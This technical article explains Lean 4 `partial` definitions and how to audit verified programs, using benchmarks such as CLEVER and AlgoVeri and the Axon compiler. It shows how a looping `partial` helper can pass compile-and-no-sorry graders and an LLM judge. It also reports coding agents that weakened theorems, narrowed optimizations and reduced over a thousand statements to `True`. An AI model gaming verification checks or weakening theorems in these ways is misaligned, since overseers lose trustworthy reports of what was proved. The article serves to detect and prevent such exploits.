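`implementation 2 3` never returns because `helper` only calls itself, just as `solve` does in the previous section. But `implementation` is an ordinary definition with the required type, and the theorem has a complete proof.

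According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, an audit of CLEVER, the benchmark's harness scores an answer by building a new Lean file from the model's output and checking that it compiles and contains no `sorry`. The file above passes both checks. CLEVER also comes with example inputs for each implementation. These should expose this helper, which hangs on every input, but would miss one that hangs only on inputs outside the examples.

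The trick is pointless for adding two numbers, because the instance already contains the answer. It would save work on problems where proving that an answer exists is easier than computing it. One task in *AlgoVeri* is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. An efficient algorithm and its proof both take some thought, but it is easy to see that a longest one exists, because the empty subsequence counts and no subsequence is longer than the list. A model could turn that argument into a `Nonempty` instance, write a helper that calls itself, and meet the postcondition without any algorithm.

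The same argument could work with a `noncomputable` definition that picks the number with the axiom of choice. Lean would have no code to run for that definition, and would report an error if the file required the function to be compiled. A `partial` definition does have code, so Lean doesn't report that error.

### The bans in AlgoVeri and Maestro

*AlgoVeri* contains 77 textbook algorithms, each specified in Lean and two other verification languages, Dafny and Verus. Its Lean prompt tells the model not to "bypass the compiler" and lists `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `constant`, `partial`, `unsafe`, `extern` and `implemented_by` as examples. Unlike `sorry` and `axiom`, `partial` can't make a false theorem pass. It belongs on the list because of programs like the one above, where the code is useless even though the theorem is true.

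The benchmark's sample solution in Lean uses the same construction legitimately. It finds where a number belongs in a sorted array, using a helper that returns a position together with a proof that everything before it is smaller than the number and nothing after it is. The main theorem just extracts that proof. The helper ends with `termination_by seq.size - i`, and that line makes the result a theorem about a search that finishes. If someone replaced the line with `partial` and supplied a proof that a suitable position exists, the main theorem's proof could stay much the same.

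After Lean accepts a solution, a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm. The judge's prompt contains a list of warnings, marked as incomplete, that covers `sorry`, `admit`, empty function bodies and borrowed library functions but not `partial`. The judge should notice a helper that only calls itself, but one that loops on just a few inputs would be harder to spot.

AlgoVeri allows some missing termination proofs in its own files. According to its prompt, supporting definitions may contain `decreasing_by sorry`, which tells Lean to assume that the recursion terminates. Unlike `partial`, this makes the function's equations available to proofs, but if the assumption is wrong, those equations may be contradictory, though `#print axioms` does report the `sorry`.

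*Maestro* is stricter and requires its coding agent to write code that is "total, computable, and kernel-checkable", with no `sorry` even in a termination proof. It also bans `partial def`, `unsafe`, `opaque`, `implemented_by` and `Float`, Lean's floating-point type, whose operations are also opaque to proofs. A second agent, which tests the code before any proving starts, has the same list of banned features.

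The prompt also calls for "usable equations" for loops and recursion, which goes beyond termination and is closer to what a prover needs. A function can pass Lean's termination check and still be very hard to reason about, for instance if its recursion goes through a library function that the prover would have to reconstruct. A rule that banned only the `partial` keyword would still allow such a function.

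Partial definitions are a particular problem for Maestro because it uses failed proofs to find bugs. On one AlgoVeri task, a network-flow algorithm, the first version passed all the tests. The specification treated repeated edges in an unusual way, and the agents found the bug only after they failed to prove some goals and one of them produced a graph on which the code was wrong. With a partial definition, the agents would have failed to prove those goals whether or not the code was right. They could still have found the graph by running the program, but they couldn't have refuted the theorem in Lean, since the kernel can't calculate what the function returns.

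Maestro's instructions for its planning agents also contain a version of the replacement test. To claim that a fact about an opaque symbol is independent of what the file assumes, an agent must give two complete models that satisfy those assumptions. For `n < nextPrime n`, one model could define `nextPrime` as the function that adds 1, which makes the inequality true, and the other as the function that always returns 0, which makes it false.

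The ban doesn't seem to lower scores much on these benchmarks. With the four main models its developers tested, *Maestro* solved 75 or 76 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks and all 189 tasks in Verina, another Lean benchmark. These results are unsurprising for textbook algorithms, since a strong model can prove that they terminate.

### How often do models use it?

AlgoVeri doesn't count how many solutions used `partial`, and the count can't be worked out from its other figures. For example, Lean accepted 18 of the 77 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and the judge then rejected nine of the 18. The paper describes two kinds of rejected solution, those that cheat and those that implement a simpler algorithm than the task requested, but it doesn't give separate numbers for individual tricks. Even those numbers wouldn't include a partial helper that the judge missed, because that solution would be among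 the nine it accepted.

Gloeckle and colleagues measured a different shortcut, using a method that others could copy. Their tasks called for imperative code, but models often wrote a functional solution and wrapped it in a single `return`. GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the Verina tasks when nothing prevented this, and 51.9% after the team added a language model to judge whether the code was really imperative. So models take shortcuts that a benchmark allows, at least when the shortcut makes the task easier. Whether `partial` makes a task easier depends on the theorem, and for most specifications it makes the proof impossible.

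Counting uses of `partial` would be simpler, since a program can search for the keyword without judging style. A natural place to start would be the solutions behind *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, in which three coding agents attempted all 161 CLEVER problems. The public records contain only cryptographic hashes of the generated code and proofs, to keep answers out of future training data, but the researchers offer the full versions on request.

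Such a count would still leave out ordinary software projects, which are the more worrying setting. No benchmark sets the theorem in advance there, so a model can mark a function `partial` and then prove something else.

### What Lean's commands report

`#print axioms`, the command people use most often to audit a Lean proof, gives no warning about `partial` definitions, because Lean treats them as opaque constants, not axioms. At most, it may list the axiom of choice if Lean used a `Nonempty` instance to justify the definition, but that is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so readers are unlikely to take it as a warning.

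`#print` followed by a name displays that name's entry in the logic. For `gcdRun`, the faulty function in the gcd example, it shows an opaque constant and its type. This helps confirm a suspicion, but the reader has to know which name to check.

The `#print opaques` command, from the Batteries library, lists the opaque definitions, including partial ones, that a given declaration depends on. It lists `gcdRun` when run on `main`, but should not when run on `gcdModel_dvd`, the theorem in the gcd example, because the theorem doesn't involve that function. People auditing a proof naturally start from the theorem, and here they would miss `gcdRun` by doing so.

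The command can also miss partial functions that are called only by other partial functions. Suppose `main` calls a partial function `parse`, which calls another partial function, `skipSpaces`. The logic's entry for `parse` contains a dummy value in place of the programmer's code, so the command finds `parse` but not `skipSpaces`. To find `skipSpaces`, someone has to read the source of `parse` or repeat the search on the functions that `parse` calls.

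Searching the source text for the word `partial` avoids that problem but misses partial definitions in imported libraries, such as the one Lean used for `while` loops in August 2025. It also produces false alarms. It matches definitions marked `partial_fixpoint`, which keep their equations, and non-recursive definitions marked `partial`, on which Lean has been ignoring the keyword.

### SafeVerify and Comparator

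*SafeVerify* compares two compiled Lean files, a target with gaps and a submission meant to fill them. It rechecks both files with the kernel. It then requires every declaration in the target to appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and allows only the three standard axioms.

Its README gives two accounts of how the tool handles partial definitions. According to the list of checks, the tool raises an exception for any definition marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which suggests that it never accepts them. But the command-line options include `--disallow-partial`, which makes any partial constant an error "when enabled", and some of the examples run the tool without it. This suggests that the tool accepts partial definitions by default. For anyone who depends on the ban, it is safer to pass the option explicitly and test it on a small file containing a partial function.

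The option matters most for helpers that exist only in the submission, because the target has no counterpart to compare them with. In the example above, every declaration that the target mentions would have the right kind and type, even though `helper` is partial. If the target instead contains `def implementation` with a `sorry` for its body, and the submission marks that function `partial`, the comparison of kinds should fail even without the option, because one is a definition in the logic and the other is an opaque constant.

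A similar problem arises when the target itself contains a partial function that the submission is supposed to leave unchanged. SafeVerify compares the values of opaque constants, but the value of a partial definition is the dummy value. SafeVerify could therefore treat two functions with the same type and different code as identical, unless it also compares the hidden auxiliary functions that hold the code.

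According to its README, SafeVerify also doesn't check for `implemented_by`, `extern` or `noncomputable`, which are hard to detect in compiled files. The README recommends searching the source for them. SafeVerify examines only the definitions in the submitted file, not those in its imports, so a `while` loop that relies on a partial library function should get past `--disallow-partial`.

For the gcd example, the checks compare as follows:

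| Check | Result on the gcd file | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms gcdModel_dvd` | Nothing unusual | Every partial definition |
| `#print gcdRun` | An opaque constant | Any function the reader doesn't think to ask about |
| `#print opaques main` | Lists `gcdRun` among others | Partial definitions called only by other partial definitions |
| Text search for `partial` | Finds `gcdRun` | Partial definitions in libraries |
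| *SafeVerify* with `--disallow-partial` | Rejects the file | Imported partial definitions, `implemented_by`, `extern` |

Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalization checks submissions with a tool called Comparator. The leaderboard's problems are mathematical theorems, and banning `partial` would not make those results any sounder, because a partial definition can't make Lean inconsistent. The SafeVerify README also describes its own rule against `partial` as mainly relevant to coding tasks.

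Maestro's prompts happen to make the same distinction. The agents that write code may not use `partial def`. The agents that write proofs may add supporting definitions, and their instructions forbid `axiom`, `opaque` and `constant` but don't mention `partial`.

### A ban also rejects sound code

Mario Carneiro has pointed out that a function that depends on a partial definition may still terminate. `nextPrime` and `gcdRun`, for example, always return. Marking a definition `partial` means only that nobody gave Lean a termination proof, so a tool that rejects every partial definition will reject many programs that work.

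For some benchmark problems, no termination proof is known. CLEVER's problem 39 asks for the nth Fibonacci number that is prime. The obvious program goes through the Fibonacci numbers and counts the primes, and it returns the right answer whenever there are enough of them. Whether there are infinitely many is an open question, so nobody knows if the program terminates for every n. Problem 123 involves the Collatz process, whose termination is also an open question. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* classifies both problems as infeasible for this reason. In ordinary software, marking such a search `partial` would be reasonable, and a comment explaining why would be more informative than an arbitrary limit on the number of steps.

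These false alarms are tolerable in a benchmark because the tasks are small, nearly all of them have terminating solutions, and a model that breaks the rule can try again. In larger projects, a ban on all partial definitions would reject compilers like Axon, whose partial definitions are easy to see and are in parts that its author doesn't claim to have verified.

Banning `partial` wouldn't have fixed the gcd example either. `gcdRun` terminates, and a model could satisfy the ban by supplying the short termination proof. The program would still be wrong, the theorems would still be about `gcdModel`, and `--disallow-partial` would not flag anything. Without `partial`, someone could find the bug by trying to prove `gcdRun` correct, but the ban doesn't require that proof.

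### Checking a program from its entry point

For a project that describes itself as verified, the more useful question is which theorems apply to the code that runs. A reader can check this in a few steps, most of which take minutes on a small project:

1. Find the function that users actually run. For a program this is usually `main`, and for a library it is whichever functions other people call.
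2. Run `#print opaques` on it. An opaque constant that also has an auxiliary definition ending in `_unsafe_rec` is a partial definition.
3. Read the source of each partial definition and repeat the search on the functions it calls.
4. Search the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which can make the program run different code from the code in the theorems.
5. Read the statement of each advertised theorem and note which functions it is about. If the program doesn't call them, look for a theorem that connects them to the functions it does call.
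6. Where a theorem is about a function that calls a partial one, use `generalize` to replace the partial function with a variable. If the theorem is still provable, it holds whatever that function returns, apart from what its return type guarantees.
7. Run `#print axioms` on the theorems that are left, to rule out a `sorry` or an unexpected assumption.

On the gcd file, step 2 finds `gcdRun`, and step 5 shows that both theorems are about `gcdModel` and that nothing connects it to `gcdRun`. If the model had removed `partial` and proved termination, step 2 would have found nothing suspicious, but step 5 would have given the same result. On the CLEVER example, step 2 finds `helper`, and its one-line body shows that it never returns.

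## When can a verified program safely call a partial definition?

The Axon compiler calls partial definitions whenever it optimizes a program, and its correctness theorems still cover the optimized code because Axon checks what those definitions return. Nobody can prove in Lean that an optimizer marked `partial` preserves a program's meaning, but one can prove that a checker accepts only results that preserve it.

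Axon translates a small language modelled on Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. Claude Code wrote all of it in 34 days, including the language definition and the proofs, under the supervision of Rinard, who gives these line counts, without comments and blank lines:

| Kind of declaration | Lines | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem` | 30,997 | Statements and their proofs |
| `def` | 5,680 | Ordinary functions and values |
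| `partial def` | 750 | Code in the parser, optimization passes and program analyses |
| `inductive` | 529 | Types and relations defined by constructors |
| `structure` | 166 | Record types |
| `abbrev` | 28 | Abbreviations |
| `instance` | 25 | Type class instances |
| `opaque` | 7 | Floating-point operations |
| `axiom` | 6 | Assumptions about floating-point operations |
| Total | 38,188 | |

Partial definitions make up 2% of the total, but much more of Axon is unproved. The parser (about 650 lines) and the optimizations (about 1,350) are both unproved, and well over half of that code isn't marked `partial`.

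### A theorem about every candidate

The same method can repair the faulty gcd program. In the version below, the partial function `search` returns a number g and two integers, x and y, as evidence. `search` has the same bug as `gcdRun` and stops too early, when b is 1.

```
structure Candidate where
  g : Nat
  x : Int
  y : Int
deriving Inhabited

partial def search (a b : Nat) : Candidate :=
  if b ≤ 1 then ⟨a, 1, 0⟩
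  else
    let c := search b (a % b)
    ⟨c.g, c.y, c.x - (a / b : Nat) * c.y⟩

def check (a b : Nat) (c : Candidate) : Bool :=
  a % c.g == 0 && b % c.g == 0 && c.x * a + c.y * b == c.g

def pick (a b : Nat) (c : Candidate) : Nat :=
  if check a b c then c.g else gcdModel a b

def gcdChecked (a b : Nat) : Nat := pick a b (search a b)
```

`check` tests that g divides a, that g divides b, and that xa + yb = g. The last test makes g the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both a and b also divides xa + yb, and therefore g. For 12 and 8, `check` accepts g = 4 with x = 1 and y = -1. It rejects g = 2 for every x and y, because 12x + 8y is always a multiple of 4.

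That argument can be turned into a Lean proof of this theorem:

```
theorem check_sound (a b : Nat) :
    ∀ c : Candidate, check a b c = true → c.g = gcdModel a b
```

In words: for every candidate c, if check(c) accepts, c is correct. The theorem doesn't mention `search`. The rest is short:

```
theorem pick_correct (a b : Nat) (c : Candidate) :
    pick a b c = gcdModel a b := by
  unfold pick
  split
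  next h => exact check_sound a b c h
  next => rfl

theorem gcdChecked_correct (a b : Nat) :
    gcdChecked a b = gcdModel a b :=
  pick_correct a b (search a b)
```

If `check` accepts `c`, `check_sound` gives the result. If it rejects `c`, `pick` calls `gcdModel`, so both sides are the same. The final theorem substitutes `search a b` for `c`, and it passes the replacement test because `pick_correct` holds for every candidate.

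For 9 and 4, `search` returns g = 4, which `check` rejects because 4 doesn't divide 9. `gcdChecked` then falls back on `gcdModel` and returns the right answer, 1, so the bug in `search` only wastes time.

There is little reason to use this method for greatest common divisors, since `gcdModel` is a good program by itself. The method is useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find, and when the fallback is correct but slow. A refined return type is an alternative, but `search` would then have to construct a proof instead of only returning three numbers.

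The idea is older than Lean. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes part of CompCert, a C compiler verified in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. It shows that, in general, an unverified compiler followed by a verified validator amounts to a verified compiler. When the validator rejects a result, the compiler can report an error or, if the step was an optimization within one language, keep the code from before that step, as Axon does.

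### How Axon checks an optimization

For Axon, an optimized program is correct if it can't do anything that the original couldn't. For example, if it halts with certain values in its variables, the original can halt with those values too. Compilation proceeds as follows:

1. The parser turns the source text into a syntax tree, and the compiler checks that the tree is well formed.
2. A verified function breaks the tree down into a list of simple instructions.
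3. An unproved optimization pass takes those instructions and returns new ones, along with a certificate.
4. The compiler confirms that the certificate is about the program it gave to the pass, and a verified checker examines the rest.
5. If the checker accepts the certificate, the new program replaces the old one. Otherwise the compiler discards the new program and continues with the old one.
6. After the last pass, a verified code generator produces assembly instructions, and an unverified printer writes them out as text.

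Suppose a pass replaces `y := x + 3` with `y := 5` because x is always 2 at that point. The certificate lists facts about each program separately, such as x = 2, and facts that connect the two, such as y having the same value in both afterwards. It also matches each step of the new program with a path through the old one. The checker works through the instructions symbolically and tests whether each fact follows from the earlier ones. It checks 31 conditions in all, including that the new program introduces no division by zero.

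A pass can be wrong on some inputs as long as a checker rejects its incorrect output. One early pass, which moved constants out of loops, assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop has that value throughout the loop. That is false if the loop sets the variable to two different constants. The checker rejected the pass's output for such loops, and the optimization was still sound for loops that gave each variable only one value.

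In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had a coding agent write three optimizations both with certificates and with full proofs. Removing unreachable code took the agent 18 minutes with certificates and almost six hours with a full proof. Full proofs took about eight times as long for the other two. The gap falls to roughly four times if the time spent improving the checker is included, which seems fair for anyone starting without a checker. Axon's checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof.

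Checking also takes time at each compilation. In Axon, it accounts for about 90% or more of the optimization time for several simple passes, but less than 2% for register allocation, the most complex pass, which decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers.

### Conditions for relying on the check

A project could prove `check_sound` and never call `check`, so the theorem that matters is the one about the function people run, here `gcdChecked`. In Axon, the agent had essentially finished proving the checker's key properties by day 26, but work such as connecting the proofs to the compiler's main function continued until day 33.

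Once there is a theorem about the whole function, Lean enforces several conditions by itself. The proof of `pick_correct` fails if someone changes `pick` to return `c.g` even after a rejection, or adds a fast mode that skips the check. It also fails if the fallback is `gcdRun` instead of `gcdModel`, because nobody can prove the two are equal. Axon's fallback is the program from before the pass, which earlier theorems already cover.

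The check must also confirm that the certificate is about the actual input. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes an Axon pass that removed unreachable code from its input and then wrote a certificate about the shortened program. Axon rejected the certificate because the pass had received the original program, not the shortened one. Without this comparison, Axon could have accepted a valid certificate about the wrong program. The theorems about `gcdModel` have the same problem in a project that runs `gcdRun`.

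The program must also use the same value it checked. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) shows what can go wrong when verified code calls an outside OCaml function that adds 1 to a hidden counter and returns the new value. In Coq, two calls with the same argument provably give equal results, but in the running program they never do. Checking the first result would therefore not protect a program that used the second. `pick` avoids this by receiving the candidate once, as an argument. In Lean, this risk comes mainly from foreign code, since a partial definition can't keep such a hidden counter.

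The checker that runs must also be the one in the proof. Axon has a theorem connecting its two versions of the checker. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean port of CompCert written by AI agents. The port also has an unproved register allocator followed by a verified validator. To make the compiler faster, the agents replaced some functions using Lean's `csimp` attribute. Unlike `implemented_by`, `csimp` requires a proof that the replacement equals the original.

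### Weakened theorems

Axon's agent tended to weaken theorems or leave gaps when proofs got difficult, which matters because the method depends on what the final theorem states. Rinard reports that at other times the agent kept trying to prove something false or very hard, and that the solution was often to add a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem easy to prove.

Some proofs failed because a check was missing. Axon's intermediate code gives integer and boolean registers different names, but two names can refer to the same physical register, so writing to one could change the other. A proof about the code generator failed until the checker tested that different names referred to different registers.

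In the comparison of the two approaches, the agent also limited the optimizations to make full proofs easier. It first replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them. Its first version of another optimization handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. Rinard had to tell it to remove these limits. A narrower optimization is still correct, but it does less than its name suggests.

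A weakened theorem can be harder to notice. In the CompCert port, the first audit of the translated definitions found 1,091 theorems and similar statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove. The build hadn't exposed this, partly because it compiled almost nothing, as its main file imported none of the translated modules. Wang and colleagues had the statements restored before the large-scale proof work began.

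A theorem about the whole program also helps catch weakened statements. If someone replaced the statement of `check_sound` with `True`, the proof of `pick_correct` would fail. Nothing else in the file would fail if the same were done to `gcdChecked_correct`, so a person has to read that statement.

### What the checker doesn't protect

A checker can run only after the pass returns. If `search` looped forever, so would `gcdChecked`, but `gcdChecked_correct` would still have a valid proof. Axon has a theorem that its compiler produces assembly code for every well-formed program, but the theorem can't rule out a pass that hangs, because in Lean's logic a partial definition has a value at every input. Axon repeats one group of passes at most five times, but this doesn't limit how long each pass runs. Compiling without optimizations avoids the passes.

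A pass might also return promptly but have its output rejected every time. The correctness theorem would still hold, but users would get slow code. Leroy notes that even a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified. Axon's theorem about producing assembly code excludes that case but doesn't guarantee any optimization. The evidence that Axon's optimizations take effect comes from benchmarks, where its optimized code ran more than five times as fast as its unoptimized code on average.

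In the first round of testing Axon on random programs, the rejections involved 21 different combinations of pass and failed condition. Over the full set of tests, agents made 14 repairs to eliminate rejections, six to passes and eight to the checker, which had been too strict. In one case the checker caught a real error that could have made the compiled program give wrong results. The register allocator had put two variables in the same register while the program still needed one of them.

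The checker also enforces only what its specification covers. Axon's register allocator once used x18, a register that macOS reserves. Rinard points out that a correctness proof could easily miss this, because Axon's machine model describes the processor and not the operating system. A test caught the error when a compiled program's results differed from a reference version's. The agent then added a check that forbids x18 and two other reserved registers.

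The checker doesn't cover the parser, the printer or the machine model. Rinard had looked over them but hadn't audited them rigorously. In the later tests, agents ran 8,200 random sequences of assembly instructions on both the machine model and a real processor, and 82% exposed a defect in the model or the printer. For some instructions, the printer ignored the register it was given and always used the same one. The model also compared negative floating-point numbers in reverse order. The sequences deliberately included many extreme values, so the 82% isn't the share of ordinary programs that Axon would have compiled wrongly. All of these defects were compatible with Axon's correctness theorems.

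The parser did worse on its own test, in which the agents generated random syntax trees, printed them as source text and tried to read them back. All 13.77 million attempts failed on the first line, because the source-text printer wrote a separate declaration for each variable and the parser expected a single declaration. Rinard reports that agents repaired every defect the tests found, and that new random tests found no more. When a repair to the parser or either of the two printers did not change the machine model, no proof had to change, because no proof covered that code.

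## How can a loop be written first and proved to terminate later?

Until June 2026, every `while` and `repeat` loop in Lean ran through a partial definition in Lean's library, so nobody could prove anything that depended on what a loop returned. Lean now has an equation for most of these loops, so a programmer can write and run a loop, then prove later that it terminates, without changing the loop. The library also has a more general tool that does this for other recursive functions.

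### An attempt to derive `False` from a loop

Gallicchio (2022), in *how to tell if defs rely on partial defs?*, tried to derive a contradiction from an endless loop. The function `infLoop` sets x to 0, adds 1 to it forever, and would return x if it ever stopped. Gallicchio planned to prove that `infLoop ()` equals `infLoop () + 1`, which would imply `False` because no number is its own successor.

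The proof got through the outer layers of the loop's code and stopped at `Lean.Loop.forIn.loop`, the partial definition underneath. Mario Carneiro replied that the proof assumed a partial definition satisfies its defining equation, which is "generally false".

For `infLoop`, though, the equation is harmless. Let g(x) be the number the loop returns if it starts from x. One round changes x to x + 1 and continues, so the equation is g(x) = g(x + 1), which every constant function satisfies. The equation doesn't imply g(0) = g(0) + 1, which Gallicchio needed.

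An endless loop does cause a contradiction if each round leaves something behind in the result. Take a monad that counts steps, in which a computation is a pair of a step count and a result, and running two computations in sequence adds their counts. Suppose each round of a loop takes one step and then continues from the same state a. Whatever value the logic gives this loop, it is some pair (n, r), and the equation then says:

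```
(n, r) = (1 + n, r)      one step, followed by the same loop again
     n = 1 + n
```

No natural number n satisfies this. An unfolding equation for all loops in all monads would therefore make Lean inconsistent, even though the equation for `infLoop` alone would not.

### The equation for `while`

Arnez (2025) pointed out in *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs* that the equation is safe for most monads. The proposal included a working replacement for `Lean.Loop.forIn`, built with `partial_fixpoint`, and a sample proof about a loop in a fairly complicated monad.

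In November, Bentkamp (2025) suggested much the same thing in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* and offered to write the code. Two Lean developers replied with other plans. Sebastian Graf was considering a `while ... decreasing` syntax, in which the programmer would give the termination proof along with the loop. Paul Reichert wanted to let programmers defer the proof, but was still checking that this would fit the compiler's behavior. Graf thought the second quarter of 2026 was realistic if the team took on the work.

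The change arrived in that quarter. Lean 4.31.0 (2026), released on 13 June, introduced a function called `whileM` and made existing `while` and `repeat` loops expand through it, with no edits to their source. By late November, Lean's *Init.While* had renamed the function `repeatM`. It takes a starting state `a` and a function `f` that performs one round. The result of a round is either `.inl` with a new state, in which case the loop continues, or `.inr` with a final result. The unfolding lemma amounts to this equation:

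```
repeatM f a = do
  match ← f a with
  | .inl a' => repeatM f a'
  | .inr r  => pure r
```

The release notes call the lemma `whileM_eq`, but that name belongs to an internal version, which needs to be given a solution of the loop's equation. The public version, in Lean's *Init.Internal.Order.While*, is now called `repeatM_eq_of_monadTail`, and it constructs the solution itself. It has three hypotheses:

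- `m`, the type of computation that the loop runs in, is a monad.
- The type of the final result is `Nonempty`.
- `m` has an instance of `Lean.Order.MonadTail`. The instance provides an ordering of the monad's computations, which Lean uses to construct a least solution of the loop's equation.

The third hypothesis excludes the step-counting monad, which can't have such an instance because the lemma would then imply n = 1 + n.

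A companion lemma gives the equation for `Lean.Loop.forIn` itself. It also requires the monad to obey the monad laws, but it needs no `Nonempty` instance because the loop's starting value already shows that the type is nonempty.

### A measure and an invariant

An equation is enough to follow a loop for a fixed number of rounds. To prove something about every input, one normally needs an invariant, a statement that is true before each round, and a measure, a quantity that gets smaller in each round and can't do so forever. Here is Euclid's algorithm as a loop:

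```
def gcdLoop (a b : Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut x := a
  let mut y := b
  while y ≠ 0 do
    (x, y) := (y, x % y)
  return x
```

The measure is y. The invariant is `gcdModel x y = gcdModel a b`, where `gcdModel` is the terminating version of the algorithm from the gcd example. Four facts then prove that `gcdLoop a b` equals `gcdModel a b`:

1. The invariant is true at the start, when x is a and y is b.
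2. A round preserves it. If y is not 0, `gcdModel x y` equals `gcdModel y (x % y)` by the definition of `gcdModel`.
3. A round reduces the measure, because the remainder x % y is less than y.
4. When the loop ends, the answer is right. At that point y is 0, and `gcdModel x 0` is x.

`mvcgen`, Lean's tactic for proofs about imperative code, reduces the theorem to facts of this kind once someone supplies the measure and the invariant. Both go in the proof, so `gcdLoop` contains neither. The invariant has to cover both the states from which the loop continues and the result with which it stops.

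The bug in `gcdRun` would show up in the fourth fact. With `while y > 1` as the condition, the loop can also end when y is 1, and the proof would fail in that case because x need not be the right answer.

`infLoop` has no measure, since a measure can't keep decreasing through infinitely many rounds. A proof of this kind therefore establishes total correctness of the loop, if any functions its body calls also return.

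In Lean 4.31.0 the measure had to be a natural number, but Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026) allows any type with a well-founded ordering. A programmer can write `.ofMeasure fun (i, j) => (i, j)` for a loop in which either i decreases, or i stays the same and j decreases. j may increase when i decreases. The measure can also depend on the state of a state monad. The same release made the unfolding lemma easier to use with state monads because the lemma no longer requires a `Nonempty` instance for the state type.

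The notes for Lean 4.34.0 also describe an experimental syntax for writing function contracts and `for` loop invariants directly in the code. They announce a major release of `vcgen`, the successor to `mvcgen`, for 4.35.0. Lean 4.35.0 came out on 12 October 2026, and the manual for Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026) has a chapter on each of the two tactics.

### Deferring the proof for any recursive function

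Reichert's tool handles recursion that isn't a loop. It grew out of work on iterators, which produce values one at a time. In *Extrinsic finiteness proofs for iterators*, Reichert (2025) wanted to let programmers turn an iterator into a list before proving that it is finite. Lean often can't find that proof by itself, such as when a program filters an infinite iterator.

The version now in the library, in Lean's *Init.WFExtrinsicFix*, has this type, with some details left out:

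```
WellFounded.extrinsicFix [∀ n, Nonempty (C n)]
    (R : α → α → Prop)
    (F : (n : α) → ((m : α) → R m n → C m) → C n)
    (n : α) : C n
```

`C n` is the return type, which may depend on the input. `F` is the function's body, which takes the input `n` and a second argument used for recursive calls. A recursive call on `m` requires a proof of `R m n`. The programmer chooses the relation `R` but doesn't yet have to prove that it is well-founded, which would rule out an infinite chain of such calls.

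At run time, `extrinsicFix R F n` runs the body on `n` and calls itself wherever the body makes a recursive call. If someone later proves `WellFounded R`, the theorem `extrinsicFix_eq_apply` gives this behavior as an equation that proofs can use to unfold the function. Without the proof, the function is as opaque as a partial definition, and its return type has to be nonempty for the same reason.

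`extrinsicFix` is no help for a function that loops on even one input, because R is then not well-founded. `partialExtrinsicFix` works input by input. Here it counts the steps the Collatz process takes to reach 1:

```
def next (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

abbrev calls (m n : Nat) : Prop := n ≠ 1 ∧ m = next n

def steps : Nat → Nat :=
  WellFounded.partialExtrinsicFix (C := fun _ => Nat) calls
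    fun n recur =>
      if h : n = 1 then 0 else 1 + recur (next n) ⟨h, rfl⟩
```

`calls m n` means that the function, given n, calls itself on m. Using this relation makes the proof at the recursive call trivial and leaves all the difficulty of proving termination for later.

The equation for `steps n` requires a proof that n is accessible, written `Acc calls n`. An input is accessible if everything it calls is accessible, which rules out endless chains of calls. The input 1 is accessible because it makes no calls. The input 2 calls only 1, and 4 calls only 2, so they are also accessible. That is enough to prove `steps 4 = 2` without knowing anything about the process on other numbers.

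`steps 0` calls itself, because half of 0 is 0. The input 0 therefore isn't accessible, so Lean gives no equation for `steps 0`, and the program runs forever on that input. An unconditional equation would give `steps 0 = 1 + steps 0`, the same contradiction as in the step-counting monad. Even a proof of the Collatz conjecture wouldn't make `calls` well-founded, since the conjecture is about positive numbers.

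Lean's ordinary well-founded recursion could in principle have worked similarly. It uses a combinator, `WellFounded.fix`, whose body must supply a proof at each recursive call, so Lean has to rewrite the programmer's code into that form. For a function that calls itself on every element of a list, Lean attaches to each element a proof that it belongs to the list. Breitner (2025), in *Extrinsic termination proofs for well-founded recursion in Lean*, tried leaving the code unchanged and putting everything about termination into a separate proof. This worked on a function that maps over a tree and would have been simpler to extend. Breitner dropped it because Lean also generates an induction principle for each recursive function, and deriving that principle requires the extra facts in the body.

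### What must be trusted

`extrinsicFix` has an ordinary definition in the logic, but compiled code runs a different function, a partial one that loops. The attribute `implemented_by` connects the two without a proof that they agree, and `repeatM` uses it too. A proof that `steps 4 = 2` is therefore about the logical function. Believing that the program also returns 2 requires trusting Lean's developers and the compiler.

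Reichert argued that this adds no new kind of trust, because users of ordinary well-founded recursion already rely on the compiled code behaving like the logical version. That seems right for functions that terminate on every input. Reichert was more cautious about functions that terminate on only some inputs, calling that case "a delicate issue" in October 2025. The library's documentation now states that, on accessible inputs, `partialExtrinsicFix` matches its equation both in termination behaviour and in the logic. The claim about termination behaviour concerns compiled code, so no Lean theorem can express it.

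Deferred proofs also complicate audits. In Reichert's October design, the logical definition still refers to the partial loop as a fallback for when nobody has proved termination. `#print opaques` would therefore list that loop even for a function with a complete termination proof.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the programmer must prove first | When proofs can use the equation | On an input that never finishes |
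|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded recursion | Every input terminates | Always | There are none |
| Fuel | Nothing | Always, but for the version with fuel | Stops and returns a fallback value |
| `partial_fixpoint` | Nothing, if Lean accepts the function's shape | Always | Runs forever |
| `extrinsicFix` | Each recursive call respects R | Once R is proved well-founded | Runs forever |
| `partialExtrinsicFix` | Each recursive call respects R | On inputs proved accessible | Runs forever |
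| `partial` | The return type has a value | Never | Runs forever |

Well-founded recursion is the best choice if Lean can find the termination proof itself or needs only a short hint. Fuel is the only method in the table that guarantees an answer on every input, but someone has to decide how much fuel is enough, and nobody knows a formula for how much `steps` needs.

`partial_fixpoint` takes the least work when it applies. According to Lean's manual, it accepts two kinds of function. A tail-recursive function, which returns the result of a recursive call unchanged, must have an inhabited return type. A function in a suitable monad such as `Option` may also pass the result to further steps.

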